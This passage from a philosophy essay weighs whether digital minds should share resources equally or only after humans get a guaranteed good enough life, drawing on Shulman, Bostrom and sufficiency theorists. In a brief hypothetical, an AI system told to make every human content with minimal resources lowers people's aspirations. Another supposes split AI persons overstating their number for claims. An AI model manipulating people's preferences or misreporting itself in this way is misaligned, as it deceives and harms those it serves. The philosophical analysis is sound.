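In the running example, maximising expected welfare can produce the same allocation as the two-stage rule without a threshold or lexical priority. A unit of resources given to digital minds has an expected value of 50p points, where p is the probability that digital minds matter morally. A human gains 10 points per unit below the line and 1 point per unit above it. If p is between 2 and 20 percent, maximising expected welfare therefore gives humans the first 100 units and digital minds the rest.

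But the agreement holds only if p is between 2 and 20 percent. Above that range digital minds get everything, and below it they get nothing. The range also depends on how efficient digital minds are. If a digital mind turns energy into months of life 120 times as efficiently as a human, as in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, humans come first only if p is below about 0.8 percent. The two-stage rule doesn't depend on p or efficiency, so it puts humans first even if p is 100 percent and counts digital interests in full at the second stage even if p is 3 percent.

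A defender can reply that guaranteeing humans a good enough life first avoids sacrificing them for minds that don't matter, and that counting all minds equally afterward avoids ignoring minds that do. This is a reasonable way to act while we don't know which minds matter, but it doesn't justify making the rule permanent or limiting the guarantee to humans. Bostrom and Shulman consider dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows more likely than not to be conscious, so anyone who wants to protect the minds we are surest about should extend the guarantee to many animals too.

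Uncertainty about population ethics, the theory of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, gives us a different kind of reason to guarantee humans a good enough life. On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to people who exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this view by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If so, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people.

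Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view because it gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight. Someone unsure which view is right might also set aside some resources for existing humans, even if they think creating super-beneficiaries would probably do more good. Shulman and Bostrom find this more plausible than handling the uncertainty by spending everything on super-beneficiaries, even if one thinks that probably isn't the best use of the resources.

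According to the forum post, Shulman and Bostrom overestimate how much follows from rejecting the strict view that an action is good only if it makes some person better off. The climate example counts against that view, but someone can reject it and still hold that creating happy people is neutral. That makes the case for existing people a little stronger than Shulman and Bostrom allow.

The argument from population ethics favors everyone who already exists, whether human or digital. Shulman and Bostrom say that the complications about creating people no longer apply once digital minds exist. A digital mind made last year then has the same standing as a human born last year, and a better standing than a human not yet born. Population ethics gives us a reason to be careful about creating new claimants, but not to treat existing ones differently.

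### Ties between humans

Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's child matters less. Bostrom and Shulman use parental obligations to show that two beings with the same moral status can have different claims on a particular person. Humans may have a similar bond with one another. Bostrom and Shulman mention a view they associate with the philosopher Bernard Williams, that communities or even species may favour their own members over equally deserving outsiders. States already do something like this when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners.

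Favouring one's own kind has a terrible history, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discrimination against digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They consider avoiding the comparison by basing the preference on social closeness instead of species. On this view, we could owe more to members of our own communities, human or digital, than to remote strangers.

However, a guarantee based on social closeness would include many digital minds. People may come to know AI administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants far better than they know humans on the other side of the world. Shiller describes a possible future in which companies give household robots and operating systems charismatic personalities to secure brand loyalty, with each personality unique to one customer and available only from one company. Even people who dislike the idea at first may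 change their minds after pleasant interactions. The guarantee might then cover somebody's household robot but not a farmer in another country.

The defender can fall back on species and say that being human is itself a tie, which friendship with a robot can't replace. This covers the farmer, but it gives up the appeal to shared lives that made the argument respectable, because the robot's owner and the farmer have only their species in common. The comparison with parents also weakens the case for favoring humans. Parents owe most to the children they brought into the world, and Bostrom and Shulman think that the creators of AI systems with moral status have an obligation to consider those systems' welfare. They add that early AI systems may deserve compensation, either for the restrictions we place on them for public safety or for the great benefits they bring us. If special relationships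 create special claims, some of the strongest will belong to digital minds.

### A threshold for every mind

None of these arguments clearly excludes digital minds, so we might guarantee every mind a good enough life. The main argument against doing so is Shulman and Bostrom's basic income case, in which digital minds multiply so quickly that the state soon runs out of money to pay them.

In the running example, equal payments leave every human below the line once there are more than 90 digital minds. There are ten humans and 1,000 units to share. A human needs 10 units to reach the line, and a digital mind, at 50 points per unit, needs 2. With 90 digital minds, everybody gets 10 units, which is exactly what a human needs.

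The forum post replies that non-discrimination doesn't require equal payments, because equal resources are not the same as equal welfare. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others can't claim, and few people consider this unfair. On this view, the state can also pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more.

The reply is correct, although Shulman and Bostrom do consider unequal payments. Theirs go to whoever gains most from each unit, and so to digital minds. Payments by need give more to humans instead. With these, the state can afford to bring everyone to the line until there are 450 digital minds, five times the earlier limit of 90. But a population that can copy itself grows from 90 to 450 in fewer than three doublings.

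The table shows what happens as the number of digital minds grows. In the third column, the state keeps everyone at the same level when it can't bring them all to the line. In the last two columns, it first brings the humans to the line and then spreads the remaining 900 units evenly over the digital minds.

| Digital minds | Humans, equal payments | Everyone, payments by need | Humans, two-stage rule | Each digital mind, two-stage rule |
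|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 100 or more | 100 | 500 |
| 450 | 22 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 950 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 47 |
| 4,950 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 9 |

Of the three shortfall measures, keeping everyone level is the best for humans. If the state instead minimises the number of minds below the threshold, it can lift five digital minds to the threshold with the resources needed to lift one human. If it minimises total shortfall, each unit of resources removes 50 points of shortfall for a digital mind and 10 for a human. In both cases humans get nothing once there are 500 digital minds, so a universal threshold can leave them no better off than having no threshold.

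The last row also contains what may be the best argument for guaranteeing humans alone. Compared with keeping everyone level, the two-stage rule costs each digital mind less than one point and gives each human 90. Anyone who compares individual losses one at a time will think that humans have the much stronger complaint. Anyone who adds the losses up will disagree, because 4,950 small losses come to 4,500 points and the humans gain only 900. (The argument is weaker still if the digital minds at the bottom are suffering while they wait.)

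All these figures depend on digital minds needing few resources. The forum post points out that Shulman and Bostrom call this plausible but give little evidence. If a digital mind needed 10 units, as a human does, payments by need would run out at 90 digital minds, just as equal payments do.

### Limiting the creation of new minds

The universal threshold fails in these examples because anyone can add claimants without providing for them. A society could stop that and keep the guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. A welfare state would soon go bankrupt unless it limited the practice, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or requiring would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs.

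Requiring a bond of 2 units for each new digital mind would keep the running example solvent, however many minds people made. This wouldn't rank humans above digital minds, since the requirement would apply to any being able to reproduce so quickly. Bostrom and Shulman think some regulation is unavoidable anyway. In their view, a universal safety net needs limits on AI reproduction almost at once, and on human reproduction only in the very long run. They would also regulate AI reproduction to stop companies and governments from creating minds whose lives would not be good enough.

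Enforcement is difficult, because a person could make thousands of minds on a privately owned computer. Bostrom and Shulman think that society would need to be able to monitor any hardware that could run them. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else, though this would not reassure everyone.

If somebody evaded the controls and created 10,000 digital minds overnight with nothing to live on, those minds would have done nothing wrong. A universal threshold would give them full claims, and keeping everyone at the same level would bring the ten humans down to about 5 points each. A human guarantee would protect the humans from this. Bostrom and Shulman accept something similar in politics. They think a state might limit the voting power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them.

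Guaranteeing every mind a good enough life, with limits on creating new minds, seems fairer than guaranteeing it only to humans, as long as the limits work. Priority for humans is easier to defend as a fallback for when those limits fail. Total utilitarians would object to both parts of this arrangement because they would want to create more happy minds.

### Two principles against discrimination

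Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against two principles that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed earlier. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements them, such as neurons or silicon. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

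The two-stage rule doesn't openly break either principle, because both are about moral status and the rule is about resources. Under the rule, a human can receive more than a digital mind with the same moral status. Bostrom and Shulman list legitimate grounds for such differences, including different interests, promises, family ties and the need to discourage harmful behaviour. They also mention differences in what a mind's substrate makes possible, especially how easily the mind can be copied.

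For the rule to pass in substance as well, one of these grounds has to justify what it does. Consider a single digital mind that thinks and feels just as a particular human does, has never copied itself, and lives at 60. Its interests are the same as the human's. Other minds' ability to copy themselves is a reason to regulate copying, but a poor reason to leave this one at 60. (Uploads, which are digital minds made from human brains, make the difficulty sharper.)

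Shulman and Bostrom also propose asking whether we would accept the same treatment of non-digital minds in similar circumstances. We can apply this test to their reactor example. If some parents produced thousands of reactor babies, most people would want to restrict the reactors. Few would guarantee a good enough life to everyone born in the usual way and leave the reactor babies to share the rest. By this test, limiting creation is the better response to fast copying, and a human-only guarantee is hard to justify until such limits have failed.

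The forum post calls the first principle badly named, because it forbids discrimination only between conscious beings. Some philosophers think consciousness requires biological neurons, so they can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. But if they are right, the second stage of the two-stage rule has no purpose.

### Artificial persons

The case for including digital minds usually begins with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could have a claim to justice without sentience. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with two "moral powers" is a full and equal member of society. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form,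 revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feelings. Understanding a principle and applying it to a case are cognitive abilities. Acting from it takes a desire to do so. Some philosophers think desire must involve feeling, while others think a stable disposition to bring something about is enough. Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens could share despite such disagreements, so it couldn't depend on one side's theory of desire.

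Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against adding sentience as a further requirement, because membership of society would then depend on something nobody can verify to everyone's satisfaction. It would also raise the question of how much sentience is enough. A person with partial anhedonia, who feels pleasure and pain only faintly, is plainly still our equal. Making standing vary with degree of sentience would create a caste system.

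They don't think any current AI system has the two powers, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately. But a system that had them would be a "self-authenticating" source of claims, meaning its claims on society would count without anyone first having to approve of its inner life. A guarantee only for humans would be hard to justify to such a system.

An artificial person might split into many copies, merge them again, restore itself from a backup and live indefinitely. Its claims would be as valid as a human's but very different in content, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not conclude that artificial persons should get whatever humans get. The first stage could therefore guarantee food, shelter and medical care that only humans can use, but it would also have to give artificial persons some protection suited to their own form of life.

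They point out that "one person, one vote" presupposes that we can count people, and that there may be no clear answer to how many persons a system contains if it can split and merge. The universal threshold has the same problem because it guarantees a minimum to each person. If a system with one claim splits into ten for an afternoon, it is unclear whether the state owes ten minimums, and the system has an incentive to say that it does.

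The second stage is no safer. A total utilitarian has to compare how much welfare different minds gain from the same resources. Rawls wanted the state to distribute "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, without examining how citizens feel about them. A person with no feelings might receive nothing under a ranking based on pleasure but still have a full claim to income and opportunities under Rawls's view.

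Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that we would owe much less to an AI system that had feelings but lacked the moral powers, much as Rawls thought that we owe animals compassion but not justice. Many people who worry about digital minds are worried about such systems, and will find this hard to accept. The view also has difficulty with infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities, a problem Rawls acknowledged and largely put off. A guarantee for every human covers them, so it can't rest on the two moral powers. Its defenders need some other reason to include humans who lack those powers while excluding AI systems that have them.

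### Consent by design

Perhaps none of this would matter if digital minds were content with the rule, and humans might be able to design them that way. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large majority of happy digital minds who wanted to uphold human rights and privileges, and to build the same motivation into their successors, could protect humans long after humans could no longer protect themselves. They think the minds' endorsement would also strengthen the moral case for the arrangement. They compare this with the common view that societies may support minorities who are expensive to look after, such as elderly and disabled people.

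Most people would be uneasy about parents genetically engineering their children to accept a particular distribution of wealth. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between this and designing digital minds to respect human interests. First, a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. Second, an engineered child might have buried desires that conflict with the engineered preference, while designers might add this respect to a digital mind lightly enough to cause no inner conflict.

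Philosophers have argued about a more extreme case, in which people design AI systems to want to serve them. Petersen argues in *The ethics of robot servitude* that this is permissible. Chomanski thinks it may well be immoral but should not be a crime, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that it would damage the servants' autonomy, even if they were happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything wrong.

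According to Bales, the servants' autonomy is damaged partly because every one of their goals derives from somebody else's, much as a deferential wife might buy the clothes her husband likes and invite the guests he wants to see. It is also damaged because their makers gave them these desires in order to benefit from them. An outside cause alone doesn't damage autonomy, since human desires have outside causes too. Bales suspects that a creator could choose a being's goals without harming its autonomy if the creator had the being's own flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it.

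A digital mind that accepts a guarantee for humans is far from being a servant. It can have its own friends, projects and ambitions, and in a rich world the guarantee would take very little from it. Bales's objection to what servants desire therefore hardly applies. His objection to where those desires come from does apply to the mind's preference for accepting the guarantee, if humans installed that preference for their own benefit. This objection is weaker if the digital mind also benefits from living in a society where neither side has reason to fear the other.

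Even if the design is permissible, the agreement it produces is poor evidence that the rule is fair, because designers could also make digital minds agree to a rule that gave them nothing. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, and that we should avoid creating minds likely to be miserable even if they would approve of their own creation. They add that consent could fail even without engineering if employers want compliant workers, since one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment.

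Bostrom and Shulman suggest guarding against manipulation by letting an earlier saved version of a digital mind inspect later changes to its motives and approve or veto them. That could make consent meaningful when humans want to add respect for the guarantee to an existing mind. It can't help with a mind that has respected the guarantee from the start, because there is no earlier version to ask.

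## What a good enough life consists of

Engineered contentment is poor evidence of fairness, in humans as well as in digital minds. This matters because, on one leading account, a human has enough when they are content. Other accounts are based on needs, freedoms, or the point at which a person has nothing more to gain. Anyone who applies the two-stage rule has to choose among these accounts, because the choice determines which humans fall short and how many resources the first stage requires.

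Nora, an imaginary citizen, is healthy, lives in a comfortable house, sees her friends often and is content with her life. A council runs her society competently. She has no vote, can't join the council and has no way to challenge its decisions, and none of this bothers her. The accounts of a good enough life disagree about whether she has one.

### Contentment

For Frankfurt, a person has enough money if she is content with what she has, or if it would be reasonable for her to be. Nora passes this test if we apply it to life as a whole, even if she believes she would enjoy having more. Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, gives the example of lifelong vegetarians who would probably like meat if somebody served it but take no active interest in getting any. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, describes Frankfurt's standard as non-comparative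 and says it may differ from person to person. That is much of its appeal, since it lets people judge their own lives.

Davies distinguishes people who don't seek more because they are satisfied with what they have from people who would like more but think that trying to get it would be too risky or expensive. The second group's contentment is a poor guide to what others owe them, because those others may be able to reduce the risk. If Nora has never asked for a vote because the council jails people who do, we can't infer from her silence that she is satisfied without one.

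According to Davies, Robert Huseby adds the condition that a person has enough only if she is content for good reason, which rules out contentment produced by manipulation. On this view, Nora has enough if she has thought about the council and decided that politics isn't for her, but not if the council's schools taught her that people like her can't understand public affairs.

Davies imagines someone who can't bear life without three or four foreign holidays a year by plane, or with the heating below 30°C. If a contentment line had lexical priority, this person's flights would come before anything digital minds need. Davies replies that the harder it would be to change the preferences that make someone find life intolerable, the stronger that person's claim. Officials could also ask for better evidence from people who seem to have everything they need.

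Other people can't form the relevant attitude at all, because a severe cognitive disability prevents them from assessing their lives. If contentment requires a positive assessment, such a person can never count as having enough, whatever anyone does for her. If it requires only that she not want more, she may count as content while she is miserable. Davies suggests also considering a simpler kind of contentment, the relaxed and pleasant feeling of having no immediate worries. This feeling requires no assessment of one's life, though Davies agrees with Huseby that having it doesn't prove that a person has everything justice requires.

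### Compassion and need

Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), looks for the threshold for a good enough life from an observer's point of view. He imagines ten rich people at a welfare level of 80 and 10,000 even richer people at 90. Somebody can give fine wine to one group or the other, which would raise each member's welfare by two points. Crisp finds it absurd to favour the ten so strongly that the size of the other group hardly matters. He concludes that special concern for the worse off must end at some level of welfare.

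To find that level, Crisp imagines an impartial spectator who puts herself in everyone's position and feels more concern for people the worse off they are. Her compassion for a being ends once its welfare is high enough for a "sufficiently good" life. She would still give a painkiller to a flourishing person with a headache, but out of ordinary benevolence, which gives that person no priority over others. Crisp's intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on Earth is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough. On this view, Nora almost certainly has enough if her life goes on as it is. Crisp measures overall welfare, so her health and friendships can make up for whatever she loses by not having a vote.

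Crisp (2003), replying to the philosopher Larry Temkin, explains that the spectator's compassion is a modified form that "tracks" just claims, so examples based on everyday compassion are unlikely to refute the account. But this also makes the account less useful for finding the threshold for a good enough life, because we need some idea of where just claims end before we can say where her compassion ends.

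Crisp presents a difficult case of his own, in which a thousand humans are in considerable pain at level 6, a contented dog is at level 3, and the line is at 5. We can either relieve the humans' pain, raising them to 20, or give the dog better biscuits, raising it to 4. If those below the line have absolute priority, we should give the dog the biscuits. Crisp is willing to take this conclusion seriously, and says he can feel something like compassion for contented animals. He also discusses Jeff McMahan's alternative, which measures how well a being is doing relative to a suitable standard. By that measure, the dog may not be badly off. The two-stage rule avoids the problem because its line protects only humans. A guarantee for every mind would bring the problem back, since large numbers of simple but contented digital minds could then take priority over humans in pain.

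A "good enough life" could mean a whole life or a person's condition now. Crisp imagines a rich woman, at 100 over her lifetime, who is dying painfully over several days and is now at 5. Pain relief would raise her present level to 25 but her lifetime level by only one point. The same money could raise a poor person from 30 to 31 for life. Crisp thinks compassion favours the dying woman, and concludes that both ways of judging welfare are necessary. This is a problem for the two-stage rule stated earlier, because it measures lifetime welfare. With the line at 100, the woman has no shortfall, so her pain relief would be weighed at the second stage against whatever the money could do for digital minds. A separate guarantee against severe suffering would avoid this.

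Basic needs are easier to check than compassion. Davies distinguishes what people need to survive, such as food and oxygen, from what they need to avoid serious harm, which may include taking part in social life. The argument for using needs is that everyone has them whatever else they want, so others can't dismiss a claim to food as a matter of taste. Nora has what she needs to survive, but whether she has what she needs to avoid serious harm depends on whether social life includes politics.

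A good enough life requires more than survival. A man who has food, shelter and medicine but spends his whole life alone in a comfortable locked room can survive, but his life isn't good enough. Crisp thinks that even a threshold based on a generous list of needs would be too low. He believes that in a society where most people are very wealthy and a poor minority have all their needs met, compassion would still favour transferring something to the minority.

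### Capabilities and freedom from duress

On Martha Nussbaum's account, Nora's friendships can't make up for her lack of a vote, because everyone must have a minimum level of each of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with others. Nussbaum argues from dignity that a life below any of these minimums is not worthy of a human being. Nora falls short on the last capability, control over one's environment, which includes effective participation in political choices. As Knight notes, Nussbaum lets societies specify the capabilities in light of local beliefs and circumstances. A council that consulted its citizens might try to defend itself on this basis, but Nora's council doesn't consult her.

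In *Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) similarly argue that a person has enough when she is free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life. They borrow the word "duress" from law, where someone who commits a crime under a serious threat is less to blame. Pressure is significant if it would impede any normal human being in the same situation. The central areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful relationships and political freedom. A person who has good opportunities to succeed in these areas but chooses not to use them still has enough.

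Axelsen and Nielsen argue against contentment as the standard for a good enough life by comparing two imaginary societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has sufficient freedom in every central area. In Squandaria, some people have little chance of a healthy life and others have never learned to think critically, but they have superb opportunities for counting blades of grass, which they enjoy so much that it exactly makes up for what they lack. If only welfare matters, the two societies are equally good, which Axelsen and Nielsen find implausible. They argue that a claim on other people has to rest on reasons those people can accept as relevant. Everyone can see why health or political freedom matters, but nobody can reasonably say that a life without grass-counting is bound to fail.

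A defender of contentment could reply that nothing is missing in Squandaria if its citizens really live just as well. The example is persuasive partly because that is hard to believe. Temkin's case of job discrimination is more realistic. Two people with plenty apply for a job, and the employer rejects one because of his race, though he will have a fulfilling life either way. If contentment is all that counts, he still has enough. Axelsen and Nielsen say he is under duress, because discrimination attacks his social standing and self-respect, and having more of something else can't make up for that.

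Axelsen and Nielsen argue that if aristocrats have two votes each and everyone else has one, those with one vote are under duress, because they have less influence and society marks them as lesser citizens. Being worse off than others can therefore put a person below an absolute line. If council members vote and Nora can't, her position is worse still. But if no human votes because digital administrators make every decision, no human is a lesser citizen than any other human, so that part of the argument no longer applies among humans. Nora still lacks a freedom that Axelsen and Nielsen consider central, but they would have to explain how much influence is enough when no human has any.

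In a later paper, Nielsen and Axelsen sort central capabilities into three categories, which relate to physical needs, a person's interests as an agent, and her interests as a social being. Nora has what she needs physically and probably as an agent, but not as a social being.

Several lines make shortfall harder to measure. When resources are scarce, somebody has to compare Nora's missing vote with another person's missing medicine, and Axelsen and Nielsen deny that a single scale can capture everything that matters. The grading rules of Basili and colleagues can describe a line with several dimensions, but they also allow better health to compensate for less education, the kind of trade-off Axelsen and Nielsen would reject.

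Davies raises a different objection to accounts that require autonomy, the ability to form and pursue one's own plans. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never have it, yet they can live well because they are happy or have loving relationships. Under these accounts, their lives would wrongly count as not good enough. Moving them closer to autonomy may do nothing for them, but the two-stage rule would still put it ahead of every interest of digital minds. Davies notes that using freedom from duress as the standard could lead to the opposite mistake of counting a bad life as good enough. A highly dependent person might face no significant pressure and still live badly because nobody gives her enough support.

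Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, puts the line where the values relevant to justice "have been completely fulfilled". Nobody at or above this line can gain any more of those values, so no unfair inequalities remain there. This is Nielsen's reply to the familiar complaint that sufficientarians ignore such inequalities. Nora is below the line if political freedom is one of the relevant values. Long life is a harder case, because someone who has lived two hundred healthy years might still gain from another. Nielsen could leave extra years off the list of relevant values, but where the line falls would then depend mainly on what he left out.

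### Choosing what to measure

We could avoid much of this disagreement by giving everyone the same amount of money or energy. Officials can verify that each human has received 10 units without asking whether anyone is content or under duress. But people need different amounts. In the running example, 10 units bring a typical human to 100 points. Suppose one of the ten humans has an illness that halves what she gains from each unit. Then 10 units bring her only to 50 points, and she needs 20 units to reach 100.

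The second stage won't correct the mistake. The next unit would give her 5 points or a digital mind 50, so a total utilitarian gives it to the digital mind. In a human society, officials who gave her too little might notice later that extra help would do her a lot of good, but here the same help would nearly always do more good for a digital mind.

A welfare threshold takes her illness into account, but it also depends on what people have learned to expect. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to circumstances. Corvino (2019) explains in *Utility, Priorities, and Quiescent Sufficiency* that philosophers worry about cases in which people have been deprived for so long that they have grown used to it and greatly lowered their expectations. If welfare means happiness, a poor woman who has learned to expect nothing may have a welfare level of 100 while a spoiled rich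 man has 80, so the first stage helps only the rich man. Corvino proposes looking at income or capabilities instead of welfare to protect people who have adapted to poverty.

A government with powerful AI could produce adaptive preferences on purpose. Suppose Nora's neighbour Victor has the same life as she does but wants a vote and is unhappy without one. If the line for a good enough life is set by contentment, the government can bring him up to it either by giving him a vote or by making him stop wanting one. An AI system instructed to use as few resources as possible to make every human content could choose the second method for everyone.

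The two-stage rule itself favours whichever method of making people content uses fewer resources. Suppose it takes 100 units to improve ten people's lives until they are content, but only 10 units to lower their aspirations until they are content with what they have. Either method reduces human shortfall to zero, so the options tie at the first stage. At the second stage, lowering their aspirations leaves 90 more units for digital minds, and those units produce 4,500 points. Even if the second stage counts the humans as 1,000 points worse off than they would have been with better lives, lowering their aspirations is still better under total utilitarianism.

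The table shows where each account places Victor before and after the government changes him.

| Account | Victor, who wants a vote | Victor, after he stops wanting one |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's contentment | Below the line, unless it would be reasonable for him to be content | Has enough |
| Huseby's contentment | Below the line | Below the line if the change was manipulation |
| Crisp's compassion | Has enough if his life is good overall | Has enough if his life is good overall |
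| Basic needs | Has enough unless political participation is a need | Has enough unless political participation is a need |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Below the line | Below the line |
| Freedom from duress | Below the line | Below the line |
| Nielsen's satiable values | Below the line if political freedom is a relevant value | Below the line if political freedom is a relevant value |

Huseby's condition protects Victor from secret tampering, but it may not protect him if the AI system spends years using true statements to persuade him that voting isn't worth the trouble. He might also agree to the treatment, as people agree to therapy for other kinds of unhappiness. Davies's reply about expensive tastes has a similar weakness. If unhappy people have weaker claims when their preferences are easier to change, a technology that made preferences easy to change would weaken almost everyone's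 claims, including those of people who want ordinary things.

Crisp's verdict on Victor stays the same only because Victor was already well off. For someone in real hardship, whether changing the person can raise their welfare depends on what welfare is. It can if welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain or the satisfaction of desires. But if welfare consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, a lonely man who is made happy to be alone still lacks friendship.

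Needs and capabilities are less vulnerable to this problem, because making someone want medicine or a vote less doesn't provide either. Axelsen and Nielsen say their objective list avoids the problems of both adaptive preferences and expensive tastes. But they count opportunities, which people may decline to use, so a government could give Victor a vote and then remove his interest in voting. Their view partly addresses this, because their list includes critical thought and they count internal obstacles as well as external ones. If the change left Victor unable to reconsider politics, he would still be below the line. It is less clear what they should say if it only made him indifferent to politics.

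People who adapt to hardship aren't always mistaken when they say they are satisfied with their lives. Davies points out that people who become disabled may adjust through critical reflection. Someone who loses her sight and comes to love music may judge her new life accurately. Discontent can also be a sign of something that a list of capabilities misses, as when a person has every opportunity but enjoys nothing. The first stage therefore works best if unhappiness can count as evidence that people lack something, but making them happy doesn't automatically count as providing it.

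### Low, high and satiation-level lines

After deciding what a good enough life consists of, we still have to decide how much of it the first stage should guarantee. Suppose the ten humans in the running example can't gain anything more after reaching 200 points, their satiation level. The table shows how the guaranteed level affects what is left for digital minds.

| Line | Units needed by ten humans | Left from 1,000 units | Left from 1,000,000 units |
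|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (low) | 50 | 950 | 999,950 |
| 100 (the line so far) | 100 | 900 | 999,900 |
| 150 (high) | 600 | 400 | 999,400 |
| 200 (satiation) | 1,100 | 0 | 998,900 |

A low line takes few resources to guarantee, but it also limits how well humans live. In a human society, most people live above the guaranteed minimum. Under this proposal, if the second stage is total utilitarian, a human at 50 stays there, because the next unit would give the human 10 points and a digital mind 50. A minimum that looks reasonable in today's welfare states could therefore become the standard of living for every human, which is a strong reason to set the line well above survival.

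The higher the line for a good enough life, the more resources people need for each further improvement. Raising it from 100 to 150 takes another 500 units, which give humans 500 points in total but would have given digital minds 25,000. In a world with a million units, those 500 are only 0.05 percent of the total, so a high line is much easier to defend if the world is very rich.

Bostrom and Shulman's "fantastically good life" is a threshold, but the usual sufficientarian arguments don't justify one that high. Crisp asks whether his spectator should raise the line if she learns that the universe contains trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. He finds the question hard, but still thinks eighty good years is enough. Super-beneficiaries could be such beings, and on his view their existence wouldn't entitle humans to more. A threshold set by basic needs would be lower still,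 and a person can be free from duress without having a fantastic life.

Bostrom and Shulman don't rely on these arguments, and a fantastically good life for everyone is a sensible aim for a very rich world. But under lexical priority, improving a human life from excellent to fantastic would come before relieving a digital mind's agony. Someone who wanted both a modest threshold and a fantastic one could give absolute priority only to the modest one.

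A satiation line can be even more demanding. With 1,000 units, it leaves nothing for digital minds, just as Shulman and Bostrom's policy A does. With a million units, humans reach satiation on 0.11 percent of the total. But digital minds get a share only if humans can reach satiation. Suppose the value of resources to a human is x/(x + k), the formula used earlier for wants with a ceiling. Getting 99 percent of what the person could want then takes 99k, and getting 99.9 percent takes 999k. No finite amount gets all of it, so humans would have first claim on everything forever. Nielsen's line therefore has to be based on values that can be fully achieved, such as having an equal vote or being free from a particular disease.

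Knight sets satiable values aside because, if nobody can be above the line, giving people below it priority over people above it makes no difference. In the two-stage rule, lexical priority still matters when the line is set at satiation, because humans below the line come before digital minds. Once every human has reached the line, the rule can give the rest to digital minds without leaving anyone just above it with an unmet claim of justice. Humans may still want more wine, if wine isn't among the values that matter for justice. If the second stage counts the pleasure of drinking it, they can compete for wine on the same terms as digital minds.

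## Who sets the level, and whether any level is arbitrary

Suppose we agree on what a good enough life consists of and set the line at 100 points. One human is at 99 and another is at 100. Their lives are almost the same, but the two-stage rule treats their claims very differently. One more point for the human at 99 outranks any gain to any number of digital minds. If the second stage is total utilitarian, one more point for the human at 100 counts only as much as one more point for a digital mind.

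The arbitrariness objection is that nobody can justify putting this drop at 100 instead of 99 or 101. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein proposed guaranteeing people the resources they need for "meaningful agency". Richard Arneson replied that agency comes in degrees, and that no particular degree of it gives rise to claims of justice. Timmer distinguishes the arbitrariness objection from the more radical objection that no line matters at all. Paula Casal, for example, finds it strange that people could "plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever".

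Small changes in the line have noticeable effects. In the running example, raising the line from 100 to 101 takes ten more units, one for each human. The humans gain 10 points in total, and digital minds lose 500. Lowering the line to 99 takes 10 points from the humans but frees only one unit in total, which is worth 50 points to digital minds. Whoever sets the line also sets the standard of living for every human in the example, because a total utilitarian second stage gives them nothing more.

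### Looking for a natural break

One reply is that a level isn't arbitrary if it is set at a real break in human life. Timmer's example is being well nourished. Once a person has enough food to be well nourished, more food may please her, but it doesn't make her better nourished in any way that matters to justice. Similarly, Timmer argues that a person can be free from deprivation, but it makes little sense to call her extremely free from it.

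This works best for single goods with an obvious stopping point, such as a course of vaccinations. A good enough life combines many goods, most of which have no such point. Even nourishment may have no clear stopping point, since a slightly better diet may slightly lower the risk of illness. Timmer concedes that natural thresholds may not exist, may differ between people, or may have nothing to do with justice.

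The running example seems to have a natural break at 100, because a human gains 10 points per unit up to there and only 1 point per unit after that. If we drop lexical priority and count each human point as worth a fixed number of digital points, any number between 5 and 50 leads us to stop at exactly 100, so we don't need to agree on the number. But this depends on the gain dropping suddenly. If each unit helped a human slightly less than the one before, valuing a human point at 6 digital points would lead us to stop much earlier than valuing it at 40. The break also shows only where further improvements start to take more resources. A cheaper medicine could move it without changing what makes a life good enough.

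Timmer also accuses critics of a fallacy. Day turns into night at no particular moment, but it doesn't follow that day and night are the same. Similarly, having enough can really differ from not having enough even if no precise point separates them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the difference is an illusion, but a weaker one to the complaint that the two-stage rule changes a person's claim enormously at a precise point. If the change from not enough to enough is gradual, the rule needs some justification other than the difference between people far below and far above that point for treating people just on either side of it so differently.

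Often we don't need to know the exact level of basic needs. When the Indian Ocean tsunami struck in December 2004, Timmer points out, huge numbers of people lacked food, housing and medical care by any reasonable standard, so nobody had to settle the level before helping them. The same is true early in the first stage of the two-stage rule, when some humans may be starving. But applying the rule also requires deciding when that stage ends, and by then every remaining case is borderline.

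### A band instead of a point

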